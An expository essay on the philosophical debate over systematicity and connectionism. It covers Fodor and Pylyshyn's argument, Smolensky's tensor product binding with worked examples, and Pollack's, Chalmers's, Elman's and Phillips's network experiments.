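Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, disputes premise 1. He argues that natural languages are not systematic in the usual sense, which requires that words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence. We can say "John put his gear down" and "John stowed his gear", but not "John put his gear" or "John stowed his gear down". Similarly, "described" cannot replace "showed" in "Alice showed Martha the book". Sorting verbs into finer kinds until the exceptions disappear would make the claim that language is systematic trivial, because words would then count as the same kind only if they could replace each other everywhere.

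These examples are about which sentences are grammatical. Anyone who hears "Alice described Martha the book" knows what Alice is supposed to have done, so the gap is in English and not necessarily in the listener's thought. Johnson grants that ungrammatical sentences can have clear meanings. He objects that people have given only two reasons to believe thought is systematic, intuition and thought's similarity to language, and he thinks both are weak. For example, he can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts that he can imagine the large sphere inside the small box.

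Phillips and Wilson describe an experiment that provides better evidence than intuition. Participants saw a string of three letters with a shape, such as NEJ with a square, and had to predict which of four strings came next. The square swapped NEJ with POB and KEF with BEJ, while a circle swapped them differently. After learning all eight combinations, participants received new strings and shapes that followed the same pattern. They could not predict the first two answers in a new set, but those two were enough to work out the other six. The 48 participants averaged 2.00 errors in eight trials with one kind of pattern and 2.67 with another, which is close to the fewest possible. They clearly transferred a structure to new material, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised a list.

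People do much worse on some other tasks. In psychologist Peter Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back, one must turn over the A and the 7, but many people don't turn over the 7. The same people have little trouble with the rule that you can drink only if you are over 21. They know to check the age of anyone drinking and what anyone under age is drinking. O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues use this result in *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* to argue that human reasoning depends heavily on content as well as form.

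This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have similar abilities for inferences of the same logical type. Classical theorists usually answer that people have the competence but sometimes fail to show it. That answer worked well for centre-embedded sentences, which overload memory. But both versions of Wason's task involve four cases and one rule, so it is less clear what would keep people from using their competence in the abstract version.

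O'Reilly and colleagues accept that people can be systematic, since people can learn logic and algebra and can tell that Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical although it makes no sense. They propose that the brain combines systems that are highly sensitive to context with others, notably in the prefrontal cortex, that handle parts more independently of each other.

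McLaughlin defends the claim that thought is systematic, but the argument may work even if thought is only slightly systematic. Fodor wrote in 1987, as quoted by Aizawa, that "just a little systematicity of thought will do", because a theory without constituents predicts none. Aizawa therefore suggests that the challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. This makes premise 1 much easier to defend but weakens the conclusion. If only some thought is systematic, the argument supports constituents only for that thought, and a theory on which all thought is systematic would have to explain the exceptions.

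### The best explanation available in 1988

Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, agrees that connectionists need to explain systematicity, but argues that the inference from systematicity to a classical mind is invalid. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on the explanations they compared. They compared structured symbols with nodes that have no parts, and said that no other explanations seemed to be available. This gave people in 1988 a reason to prefer the classical account, but only a weak reason to think that no nonclassical network could ever explain systematicity as well.

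Antony also says they beg the question when they argue that the two architectures are incompatible. They say that a connectionist network can't be classical because classical systems require representations with internal structure. They are assuming that a network's representations have no such structure, which a connectionist might deny.

Lormand identifies a more specific gap. The argument works well against networks in which each thought has a single node, but most connectionists were more interested in distributed representations, where each thought is a pattern of activity over many units. These patterns can overlap or resemble each other in ways that single nodes cannot. According to Lormand, Fodor and Pylyshyn try to extend the argument to them in one sentence of a footnote. He still expects their conclusion to survive, because he thinks the distributed models that do account for systematicity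 turn out to contain symbols with parts. To decide whether he is right, we need to know what it takes for one pattern of activity to be part of another.

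## Tensor products as a connectionist reply

The simplest way to combine several patterns of activity into one is to add them. Suppose a network represents cats by the vector (1, 0), dogs by (0, 1) and chasing by (1, 1). Adding these gives (2, 2) for "cats chase dogs". Because order doesn't affect a sum, "dogs chase cats" also gets (2, 2), so the vector doesn't show who is chasing whom. Longer vectors would have the same problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also have the same vector, as would "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P".

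This is a case of the binding problem: how a network keeps track of which pieces of information belong together. Cognitive scientists usually raise it about the brain. If seeing a red square and a blue circle only activated units for red, blue, square and circle, then seeing a blue square and a red circle would activate the same units.

One solution is to give each position its own units. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate group of input units for each position. This works, but the network has no units for an eighth letter. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, compares such groups to the registers of a digital computer and considers them unnatural in a network. He wanted a code that represents each position across many units, as distributed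 representations already did for contents. He says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The result is their tensor product, written f ⊗ r. If f has n entries and r has m, it is a table of n × m numbers. The code for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

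s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ

This is a tensor product representation. The order of the terms in the sum still makes no difference, but this is no longer a problem because each term records which role its filler occupies.

For example, let John be (1, 0) and the girl (0, 1). Let the role of agent, the one who loves, be (1, 0), and the role of patient, the one who is loved, be (1, 1). John and the agent role can have the same numbers because one is only ever used as a filler and the other as a role. We can leave out the verb to keep the tables small. With one row for each entry of the filler and one column for each entry of the role, "John loves the girl" works out as follows:

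- John ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- Girl ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).
- Their sum has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

For "the girl loves John", girl ⊗ agent has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and John ⊗ patient has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). The sum has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences now have different codes.

To find out who the agent is, we need to reverse the process, which Smolensky calls unbinding. Each role has an unbinding vector u, chosen so that

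rᵢ · uⱼ = 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise

where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add the results. The unbinding vector for the agent is (1, −1), since (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. For the patient it is (0, 1). Now take the dot product of each row of "John loves the girl" with (1, −1). The first row gives 1 and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), which is John. Using (0, 1) instead gives (0, 1), the girl. The same two vectors applied to the swapped sentence return the girl as agent and John as patient.

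Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* why this always works. Multiplying the whole code by uⱼ multiplies each filler fᵢ by rᵢ · uⱼ, which is zero for every filler except fⱼ.

Unbinding vectors exist only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If we added a role for the verb with the vector (0, 1), the agent's vector plus the verb's would equal the patient's. A structure with John in both the agent and verb roles would then have the same code as one with John only in the patient role, and no procedure could tell them apart. Vectors with two entries allow only two independent roles, so a third role requires a third entry.

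If the role vectors are not independent, a network can still use the role vector itself for unbinding, but other fillers may then intrude. Using the agent's own vector (1, 0) on "John loves the girl" returns (1, 1), an equal mixture of John and the girl. Smolensky calculates how bad this gets when the role vectors are random and have N entries. The average intrusion from one other role, relative to the correct filler, is about

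√(2 / (π(N − 1)))

which is 8% for N = 100 and 0.8% for N = 10,000. The intrusions would add up to as much as the correct filler after about 13 bindings in the first case and 126 in the second. Smolensky considers this estimate very conservative, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A network of fixed size can therefore represent longer and longer structures with gradually decreasing accuracy, whereas NETtalk's input simply stops at seven letters.

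A network can do the binding itself with a grid of units, one for each pair of a filler unit and a role unit. Each unit in the grid multiplies the activities of its pair. If we activate John's pattern on the filler units and the agent role's pattern on the role units, John ⊗ agent appears on the grid. If we then activate the patterns for the girl and the patient role, the grid adds the second binding to the first.

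If one active unit represents John and another represents the agent role, a single unit also represents their binding. This unit is Hinton's feature John-as-agent. Smolensky shows that many earlier connectionist codes are special cases of tensor products. A list of features can include John-as-agent but omit John-as-patient, whereas a full grid has a unit for every pair of filler and role. A network that can bind a filler to one role can therefore bind it to the others without learning each combination separately.

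### Nested structures and shorter codes

In "Mary thinks that John loves the girl", what Mary thinks is itself a structure. Tensor products can represent this, because the result of one binding can serve as a filler or role in another. Binding the four numbers for "John loves the girl" to a role with two entries gives eight numbers, and another level of embedding gives sixteen. In general, fillers with n entries and roles with m entries need

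n × mᵈ

numbers for d levels. If fillers have 100 entries and roles have ten, one level needs 1,000 numbers and five levels need ten million.

Smolensky's treatment of trees gives every position its own role vector. If "John loves the girl" splits into "John" and "loves the girl", and the second part splits into "loves" and "the girl", then "loves" occupies the position "left branch of the right branch". A tree that splits up to ten times in a row has 2,047 possible positions, so this representation is also large, but it makes some operations very simple. For example, one fixed matrix extracts the right branch of any tree, whatever words the branch contains, by changing the role "left branch of the right branch" to "left branch" and shortening the other roles in that branch in the same way.

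The binding problem returns when a network has to represent two structures at once. If it adds the codes for "cats chase mice" and "dogs chase birds", the sum contains the same four bindings as the sum for "cats chase birds" and "dogs chase mice". Smolensky's remedy is to use roles that include the context, such as "chaser of mice". Such a role is itself a binding, so the network can represent the whole fact as chase ⊗ cats ⊗ mice, but this multiplies the number of dimensions again.

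Tensor products belong to a family of codes called vector symbolic architectures, and some of the others avoid this growth by compressing the result. In the holographic reduced representations that Tony Plate developed in the 1990s, a binding has only as many entries as the vectors that went into it. The method, called circular convolution, amounts to adding up the entries of the tensor product along its diagonals, which wrap round at the edges. For a table with two rows and two columns, the first number is the top left entry plus the bottom right, and the second is the top right plus the bottom left. Applied to the earlier example, this gives:

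| Sentence | Tensor product, top row | Tensor product, bottom row | Compressed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| John loves John | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| The girl loves the girl | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The compressed code still distinguishes "John loves the girl" from "the girl loves John", but no longer from "John loves himself". With random vectors of hundreds of entries, such exact collisions are very unlikely. Unbinding then returns a noisy version of the right filler, and the system has to compare it with a list of known vectors and pick the closest.

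### Whether absent constituents can cause anything

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published in 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, deny that tensor products explain systematicity. Part of their objection is about causation. A classical system cannot produce "John loves the girl" without producing "John". As they put it, "you have to token the constituents of the representations that you token" (quoted in Hadley, 1996, *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*), where to token something is to produce an actual instance of it. Because "John" is present, it can affect what the system does next.

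In a tensor product, John's vector need not occur anywhere. In "John loves the girl", the agent's vector is (1, 0), so John's binding contributes his vector to the first column. The girl's binding contributes to that column as well, so the column is (1, 1) rather than John's vector. Smolensky himself called such constituents imaginary, and Fodor and McLaughlin reply that imaginary things don't cause anything.

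They also object that a vector has no unique decomposition. The code for "John loves the girl" is also the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) and (0, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), which would put some other filler in the agent role and the girl in a role we have not defined. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that classical symbols have the same problem, since we could also cut the string "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system cuts it at the spaces because of how the system works, and a tensor product network separates its codes into particular fillers and roles because of how its designer wired it. This is a good answer for a network that someone designed, but for a trained network, researchers would need evidence about which decomposition the later layers use.

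Guarini accepts that the constituents are absent and takes this to show that the network is not classical. Hadley thinks Smolensky conceded too much. According to Hadley, the vectors for John and the girl cause the complex code to have certain mathematical properties, and these cause the network to treat related sentences in related ways. Since causation is transitive, Hadley argues, the constituents are causes too. But this argument works only if the network built the code out of separate vectors for John and the girl. A trained network might compute the same numbers directly from its input without activating those vectors separately.

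A better reply is to consider what happens if we change one component. Adding (girl − John) ⊗ agent to the code for "John loves the girl" gives the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), which is the code for "the girl loves the girl". A network that unbinds the agent will then answer "the girl" instead of "John". The binding of John to the agent role therefore makes a difference to the output, which is most of what we ordinarily require of a cause. Similarly, the notes of a musical chord combine into a single air pressure at each point and moment, but a tuning fork will still respond to its own note.

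Whether John is "really there" also depends on the numbers we choose. If the patient's vector were (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the two columns of "John loves the girl" would be John's vector and the girl's, side by side, as in a register. A fixed matrix converts either code into the other, and the next layer's weights can include that conversion, so the layer can compute the same things from both codes. Smolensky notes that the choice of code can still affect what a network learns and how damage affects it. But it doesn't determine whether John can influence the output, so the causal part of the objection fails.

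Lormand defends Fodor and Pylyshyn in a different way. He compares codes without explicit parts to abbreviations, and imagines clerks in the head who save space on their blackboards by writing a short sign in place of a whole formula. To draw an inference, they have to write out the formula again. If networks must likewise recover the parts before reasoning with them, their reasoning uses explicit parts.

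For at least some operations, a network can skip this step. Multiplying the code for "John loves the girl" by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, −1) gives the code for "the girl loves John". The same matrix exchanges agent and patient in every sentence of this form, and John's vector and the girl's never appear separately. This is much simpler than Lormand's example of an inference, in which he asks how someone would use a stored belief about coffee and sugar to plan breakfast. But it shows that an operation can depend on a sentence's structure without first separating the sentence into its parts.

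### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky thought that the causes were the units and their connections, and that constituents did not have to be causes. In his view, the exact laws describe the units and connections. Smolensky (1987), in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, puts the uniform formal principles of cognition at what he calls the subsymbolic level. Symbols and rules are useful but only approximate descriptions of what large numbers of units do. He has compared this to the relation between Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are extremely accurate for planets but not for electrons, and physicists can recover them from quantum mechanics as a limiting case. Likewise, a network would behave exactly like a symbol system only in an idealized limit.

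In a tensor product representation, trees of unlimited depth need infinitely many independent role vectors, and therefore infinitely many units. A finite network can represent small trees exactly, but the roles in larger trees must interfere with one another. On this account, the unbounded grammar describes an ideal network, and people make errors with long sentences because the actual network is finite. Fodor and Pylyshyn instead attribute these errors to limited memory, which keeps people from fully using an unlimited competence.

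But tensor products don't by themselves make symbolic descriptions approximate. If the role vectors are independent, even a small network can recover the fillers perfectly, and the matrix that swaps agent and patient follows its rule exactly. The approximation has to come from the processing. Smolensky expected a network to process a parse tree by satisfying many soft constraints at once, which can outweigh one another, rather than by applying rules one after another.

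Guarini uses this to argue that such a network would not just implement a classical system. He says one level of description implements another only if the higher level gives a complete and precise account of what the system does. A BASIC program meets this standard because it determines every result the machine code produces. Smolensky's networks would not, since only a description of the individual units would predict their behaviour exactly. Fodor and McLaughlin reply that a lower-level description can always add precision, and that chemistry is legitimate even if we can't reduce it to quantum mechanics. Guarini agrees about chemistry but objects that a classical program running on flawless hardware needs no lower-level description to predict its results, whereas Smolensky's network would need one even if every unit worked perfectly. This distinction is reasonable, but which side a network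 falls on depends on how it processes its codes, which we can't determine from the codes alone.

Smolensky also gives an example in which the constituents are approximate. He subtracts a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup with coffee. This leaves features such as hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, which he calls a representation of coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can of coffee would leave burnt-smelling granules, and starting from a coffee tree would leave brown beans hanging in the air. He concludes that the network represents coffee with a family of patterns that resemble each other, rather than with a single symbol.

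Lormand replies that Smolensky has mislabelled the patterns. On Lormand's reading, the first pattern means hot brown liquid that has a burnt odour and touches porcelain, rather than coffee, and its meaning is the same in any context. To represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need a further symbol, which might well be a context-independent symbol for coffee. Whether or not Lormand is right, tensor products do not need constituents that change with context, since the vector for John is the same whether he loves or is loved.

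In later work, Smolensky describes symbolic computation as a "higher-level virtual machine" that a suitably designed network realizes. The network's patterns of activity are vectors at the lower level and symbolic structures at the higher one. This brings him closer to the classical view, but Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, observes that the vectors now encode classical trees and maintains that Smolensky's solution still doesn't work.

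Part of the remaining dispute is about terminology. Guarini says that if the mind used tensor products, there would be no language of thought, because a language of thought requires constituents that are present in the whole. People's thoughts could still be representations with causal powers, but they would be vectors rather than sentences. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that the evidence about the nervous system rules out the classical version but supports a nonclassical language of thought.

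### Permitting systematicity and guaranteeing it

Fodor and McLaughlin also object that Smolensky's architecture permits systematicity without making it necessary, since he could just as easily wire a network in which the ability to represent aRb is paired with the ability to represent an unrelated fact. They consider it a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb can think bRa, so they want a theory that makes this necessary, and they think the classical theory does.

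Smolensky answers, in a passage that Hadley quotes, that the classical theory gets systematicity "by assuming it, not by deriving it from more fundamental principles". Hadley thinks this is unfair, because classical theorists do have the outline of an explanation, in which algorithms take symbols apart and recombine them. But the symbols don't explain systematicity without those algorithms. A system could store a, R and b as constituents of aRb but have no procedure for reordering them. If a classical theorist can take suitable algorithms for granted, Hadley argues, a connectionist can take suitable weights for granted. Natural selection could have produced either. He also doubts that systematicity is a law of nature, since there is substantial evidence that children in the early stages of language learning don't show strong forms of it.

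Guarini replies that Fodor and McLaughlin compare a specific theory with a vague category. People call almost any nonclassical system "connectionist" if it could run on many simple units in parallel, and a category that broad guarantees very little. A tensor product network is more specific. Given vectors for a, R, b and the roles, it can form both aRb and bRa by the same multiplications and additions, whatever the vectors are.

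This guarantee depends on having the full grid. Smolensky mentions several earlier models whose designers discarded many of the binding units to save space, and nothing about tensor products prevents a designer from discarding the ones that bind John to the patient role. The network could then represent John loving someone but not someone loving John. Aizawa's Turing machine had the same kind of gap because its grammar was restricted. So a tensor product network with a full grid explains systematicity about as well as a classical system with an unrestricted grammar, and each explanation needs a further reason why the mind has the unrestricted version. This undermines the claim that only classical constituents could explain systematicity, although Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded as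 much in print.

The objection still applies to anyone who thinks that being a network is enough to make a system systematic. Smolensky designed his code to be systematic, but most networks get their weights from training, which doesn't require them to multiply fillers by roles. McCoy and colleagues report that codes of this form closely approximate the hidden vectors of several large language models. If so, training can produce tensor products without anyone designing them, but we would still need to explain why it does and when it fails to.

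## Networks that process structure without explicit parts

Smolensky worked out by hand how his vectors combine fillers with roles. Other connectionists left this to training, which produced vectors that stand for whole sentences but have no recognisable part for John or for loving. They claimed that a network could use such vectors to respond to a sentence's structure.

### Concatenative and functional composition

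The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two ways of building a whole out of parts. In concatenative composition, the whole physically contains its parts. For example, the formula "~P", which means "not P", contains the marks "~" and "P", and so does every longer formula built from it. Functional composition requires general and reliable procedures for making the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back, but the whole need not contain them.

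Gödel numbering, a method from logic for turning formulas into numbers, is functional. Suppose "~" has the number 3 and "P" has the number 5. The number for "~P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

The prime numbers 2 and 3 mark the first and second positions, and their exponents show which symbols occupy them. To recover the symbols, we divide 1944 by 2 as many times as possible, which is three, and then by 3, which is five. This always works because each number has only one prime factorisation. But the numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5. As van Gelder points out, every printed 5 has a flat top, and nothing in "1944" has one. The numeral's parts are the digits 1, 9 and 4, which don't stand for parts of the formula.

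Classical theories require concatenation, whereas connectionists need only functional composition. Tensor products are an example of functional composition, since unbinding recovers the fillers. Van Gelder writes that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". This slightly overstates his view, because he thinks these codes have an internal structure that isn't made of symbols. For instance, sentences with similar grammar can have nearby vectors, and a network could respond to that. In 1989 he thought that connectionists had scarcely begun to build such networks. He also conceded that the best argument for the classical approach might be that nobody could make such networks work for the full range of human thought.

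### Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory

Jordan Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes a pair of networks that learn a functional code for trees. The compressor turns two vectors of a given length into one vector of the same length, and the reconstructor turns that vector back into the original two. Together they form a memory that is recursive because the compressor's output is the right length to be used as an input, and auto-associative because the networks learn to reproduce their own input.

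One of Pollack's trees has the grammar of a sentence like "the old dog slept on the mat". He used only the categories of the words, but the steps are easier to follow with words:

1. Compress "old" and "dog" into a vector for "old dog".
2. Compress "the" and the result into a vector for "the old dog".
3. Compress "the" and "mat" into a vector for "the mat".
4. Compress "on" and the result into a vector for "on the mat".
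5. Compress "slept" and the result into a vector for "slept on the mat".
6. Compress the vectors for "the old dog" and "slept on the mat" into a vector for the sentence.

The reconstructor starts with the last vector and splits it in two, then splits the results, and so on. After each split, a separate test checks whether each resulting vector stands for a single word or for a phrase that needs further splitting.

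Training determines the vector for "old dog" by adjusting both networks until the reconstructor roughly reproduces each pair given to the compressor. But the compressor outputs that vector in step 1 and takes it as input in step 2, so every change in the weights also changes the training data, and the codes and weights have to develop together.

In his first experiment, Pollack trained the networks on seven trees, using vectors of ten numbers. Phrases of the same type ended up with similar vectors, although the training included no labels for the types. The third number, for example, seemed to separate complete sentences from other phrases. The networks could also represent 32 trees that were not in the training set, so they did more than store a list, but their capacity was far from unlimited. The method never scaled up well. Brandeis University's *High-Capacity Recursive Neural Coding*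 attributes this to flaws in the original design and reports that researchers had applied the method only to relatively small sets of trees.

Pollack also tested whether a network could use these codes without taking them apart. A larger memory had learned vectors of 16 numbers for all 16 sentences of the form "X loved Y", where X and Y were John, Mary, Pat or the man. He then trained another network to turn the vector for "X loved Y" into the vector for "Y loved X". After training on 12 of the sentences, it converted the other four correctly, although it had no explicit mechanism for finding X and Y and swapping them.

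### From active to passive

The philosopher David Chalmers ran a larger test of the same idea, first published in 1990 and described in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993). The test used active sentences, like "John loves Michael", and passive ones, like "Michael is loved by John". With five possible words each for the subject, the verb and the object, there were 125 sentences of each kind. Chalmers trained a version of Pollack's memory with three branches instead of two until it could encode and decode all 250 sentences. Each sentence then had a code of 13 numbers, whatever its length.

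A second network learned to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive counterpart. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50. When he ran its outputs through the reconstructor, all 50 decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the results were equally good from passive to active. A network that had only memorised the 75 training pairs would have done no better than chance on the new ones.

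The test was easier than it looks because the sentences were new only to the second network. The memory had already trained on all 250, so its codes for the test sentences were known to be good. When Chalmers trained the memory on only a sample of the sentences, it generalised much less well. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes the weaker generalisation to his codes for individual words rather than the type of network, and reaches 100% on his original sentences with different codes.

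Fodor and McLaughlin argued that an operation can be sensitive to structure only if the constituents are explicitly present. Chalmers takes his result to refute this. A classical program would extract "John", "loves" and "Michael" and rearrange them, while his network transforms the whole code at once. His network is a better counterexample than a matrix that swaps agent and patient in a tensor product, because nobody designed either the code or the operation. But the second network had a hidden layer of 13 units, and we can't tell from a perfect score what that layer computed. It might have partly separated John from Michael as an intermediate step. To find out, someone would have to analyse the hidden layer or change its activity and observe the effect on the output.

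Chalmers also objects to the logic of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper. They say that spreading a concept over many units makes no difference. Chalmers argues that if this were true, no network could be compositional, even one that implements a classical machine, yet they accept that such networks are possible. He thinks they wrongly assume that each concept is tied to a fixed set of units, whereas a distributed code can represent the same concept differently in different positions. One could instead read their argument as applying to all nonclassical systems, which would exempt these implementations. Chalmers replies that they would then be assuming that compositional meaning requires classical constituents.

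Fodor and McLaughlin would still say that training might just as well have produced an unsystematic network. Chalmers answers that a human brain with slightly different wiring might be unsystematic too. He says the question is whether normal development reliably leads to the right wiring, and he admits that connectionists had not shown this. His own experiment doesn't show it either, because the network had to be trained on more than half of all the possible sentences, and people learn the passive from far fewer.

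### What Elman found in hidden vectors

Pollack and Chalmers gave their networks the tree for each sentence, but the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman gave his only a stream of words. His simple recurrent network reads a word, predicts the next one, and copies its hidden vector to a set of context units, which it reads together with the following word. Each word has its own input unit, so the input doesn't mark any word as a noun or a plural. In a 1990 experiment with sentences of two or three words, the hidden vectors still came to form separate groups for nouns and verbs, and for animate and inanimate nouns.

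Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, added relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but here its object is "boys", so the next word should be a verb, and it should be plural to agree with "boys", not with the nearer noun, "Mary". Networks trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start failed to learn the task. Elman succeeded by starting with 10,000 simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones to 75% over three further stages. On new sentences, the trained network's predictions were close to the true next-word probabilities, with an average cosine of 0.852, where 1 is perfect agreement.

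The network had 70 hidden units, and the relevant distinctions did not line up with single units. Elman therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. He compared two sentences that the network had never received in training:

- "boy who boys chase chases boy"
- "boys who boys chase chase boy"

The hidden vectors for the two sentences differed along one direction, starting at the first word and ending at the main verb, which is exactly as long as the network needs to store whether the subject is singular or plural. Other directions separated subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that can't take one.

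As the network read a simple sentence, its hidden vector followed a characteristic path. A relative clause produced roughly the same path, shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside that one shifted it again. The pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding. This hurt performance most on centre-embedded sentences, which people also find hard.

This network has no single vector for "boy", because the code depends on whether the boy is a subject or an object and on which clause he is in. The differences are regular, however, so plotting the paths reveals a good deal of grammar. The plots show that the hidden vectors carry this information, but showing that the network uses these particular directions would require changing a vector along one of them and checking whether the predicted verb changes from singular to plural.

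### How new the test sentences are

All of these networks handled sentences that were absent from their training. The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, pointed out that such sentences can be new to very different degrees, and he distinguished three levels of systematicity:

| Level | What the network can process | What its training included |
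|---|---|---|
| Weak | New combinations of familiar words | Every word in every position it can occupy |
| Quasi | New sentences inside other sentences, as in "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom" | Each word in the same position in a simple sentence, as in "Jane saw Tom" |
| Strong | Words in positions that are new for them, as in "Jane saw Tom" | "Tom" as a subject, but never as an object |

Hadley argues that people are strongly systematic. For example, a child at the zoo asks what an otter is, and her mother points and says "this is an otter". Soon the child may say "this otter is chasing the other one", although she has never heard the word as a subject. Children seem to become strongly systematic gradually. In his 1996 paper, Hadley reports that Ingram, an expert on language acquisition, told him children pass through stages much like these levels.

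Early networks scored poorly by this standard. One of them, by Mark St. John and James McClelland, learned to work out who did what to whom. It trained on 1,750 of 2,000 possible sentences and got 97% of the other 250 right. But each noun filled each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so training could have left out a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were in the test set, which is extremely unlikely if the selection was random. Hadley concluded that the network showed only weak systematicity. The same reasoning applies to Chalmers's experiment, where training could have left out a word in some position only if half of the 50 test sentences had that word there. Hadley came to similar conclusions about Elman's and Smolensky's models.

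Niklasson and van Gelder agreed that it was unclear whether earlier models had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and in *On being systematically connectionist* they tried to pass a harder test. Their network used Pollack's method to encode logical formulas, then learned to turn each one into an equivalent formula, such as "if p then q" into "not p or q". It trained on formulas containing p, q and r, and it also correctly transformed formulas containing s, even when s had not appeared anywhere in training.

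Steven Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, explains how this was possible. The designers had given the codes for p, q, r and s a shared unit that marked them as propositions rather than connectives like "or". The network therefore learned how to treat anything with that unit on. When it processed s, the units specific to p, q and r stayed off, so the closest known code to its output was likely to be the code for s.

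This is not obviously cheating, since the child at the zoo also knows that an otter is a kind of animal before she uses the word. But she had to learn to sort things into kinds, and Phillips says a connectionist who relies on such similarities must explain where they come from. The similarity of words also cannot be the whole explanation, because anyone who understands "dogs" in "John loves dogs" can also understand it in "John dogs Mary", where it is a verb.

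### Why position is a problem

To remove this kind of help, Phillips gave each name a unit of its own, with no features in common. He first considered a feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output. The network receives an ordered pair such as (John, Mary) and has to reproduce it. It has one output unit for Mary in first place and another for Mary in second place. If Mary never comes second in training, the second unit should be off in every example, so weights that always keep it off fit the data perfectly. Nothing the network learns about Mary in first place affects those weights, and more hidden units or more examples of the same kind wouldn't help.

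A simple recurrent network does better, because it receives the names one at a time and uses the same units for both positions. Phillips trained one on pairs drawn from five names, one of which never came second. It correctly reproduced that name in second place 76% of the time after 50 training pairs, and every time after 200. The hidden vectors of the successful network formed four clusters, one for each name that had come second in training, and the names in first place had the same arrangement inside each cluster. He found a projection that laid the clusters on top of each other, so that (Karen, Ann) and (Karen, John) fell on almost the same point. Karen in first place therefore made the same contribution whoever came second, so this network did have reusable parts, although they were visible only after the projection.

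The success did not carry over to a slightly different task, in which the network received a pair of names and then a question about either the first name or the second. With 20 hidden units, it learned all the training examples. But in ten runs, it never answered correctly when asked for a second name that had never come second in training.

The reason is a small piece of algebra. Consider a unit that should switch on when the answer is Mary, which happens if its total input exceeds a threshold t. Let q₁ and q₂ be the inputs it gets from the two questions, a the input from a pair with Mary first, and b the input from a pair with Mary second. The unit would need

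q₁ + a > t and q₂ + a < t

q₁ + b < t and q₂ + b > t

The first line implies that q₁ is greater than q₂, and the second implies the opposite, so the network needs at least two hidden units to tell the cases apart. The output unit then has to learn separately how to respond to each position. If Mary never comes second in training, it has no examples from which to learn one of the responses. Phillips concludes that the same limit applies to Pollack's memory when it answers such questions.

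His remedy is to make the network use the same weights for every position, as tensor products do. He also allows that earlier learning could give words similar internal codes, which would help the network generalise. Today's language models have both features to some extent, since they learn vectors for words and transformers use the same weights at every position. His proof therefore doesn't show that these models must fail, though it does show that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another with the same pairs.

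### What an observer can see

Someone looking at the 13 numbers that encode "John loves Michael" in Chalmers's work will not find John in them, yet another network can use those numbers to produce the passive sentence. So the lack of visible parts is no evidence that a network ignores structure. An observer needs a decoding procedure to see the structure, just as a reader needs to know about Gödel numbering to see that 1944 can encode a sequence, but nobody can simply look up the procedure for a trained network.

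Researchers can sometimes train a network to process structure without explicit parts. Sarah Lawrence College's *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describes a network that learned to decode all the words of an encoded sentence in a single step. After training on 50 encoded sentences, it got every word right in 81% of another 50. Most of its mistakes replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb, so it recovered the grammatical category more reliably than the word.

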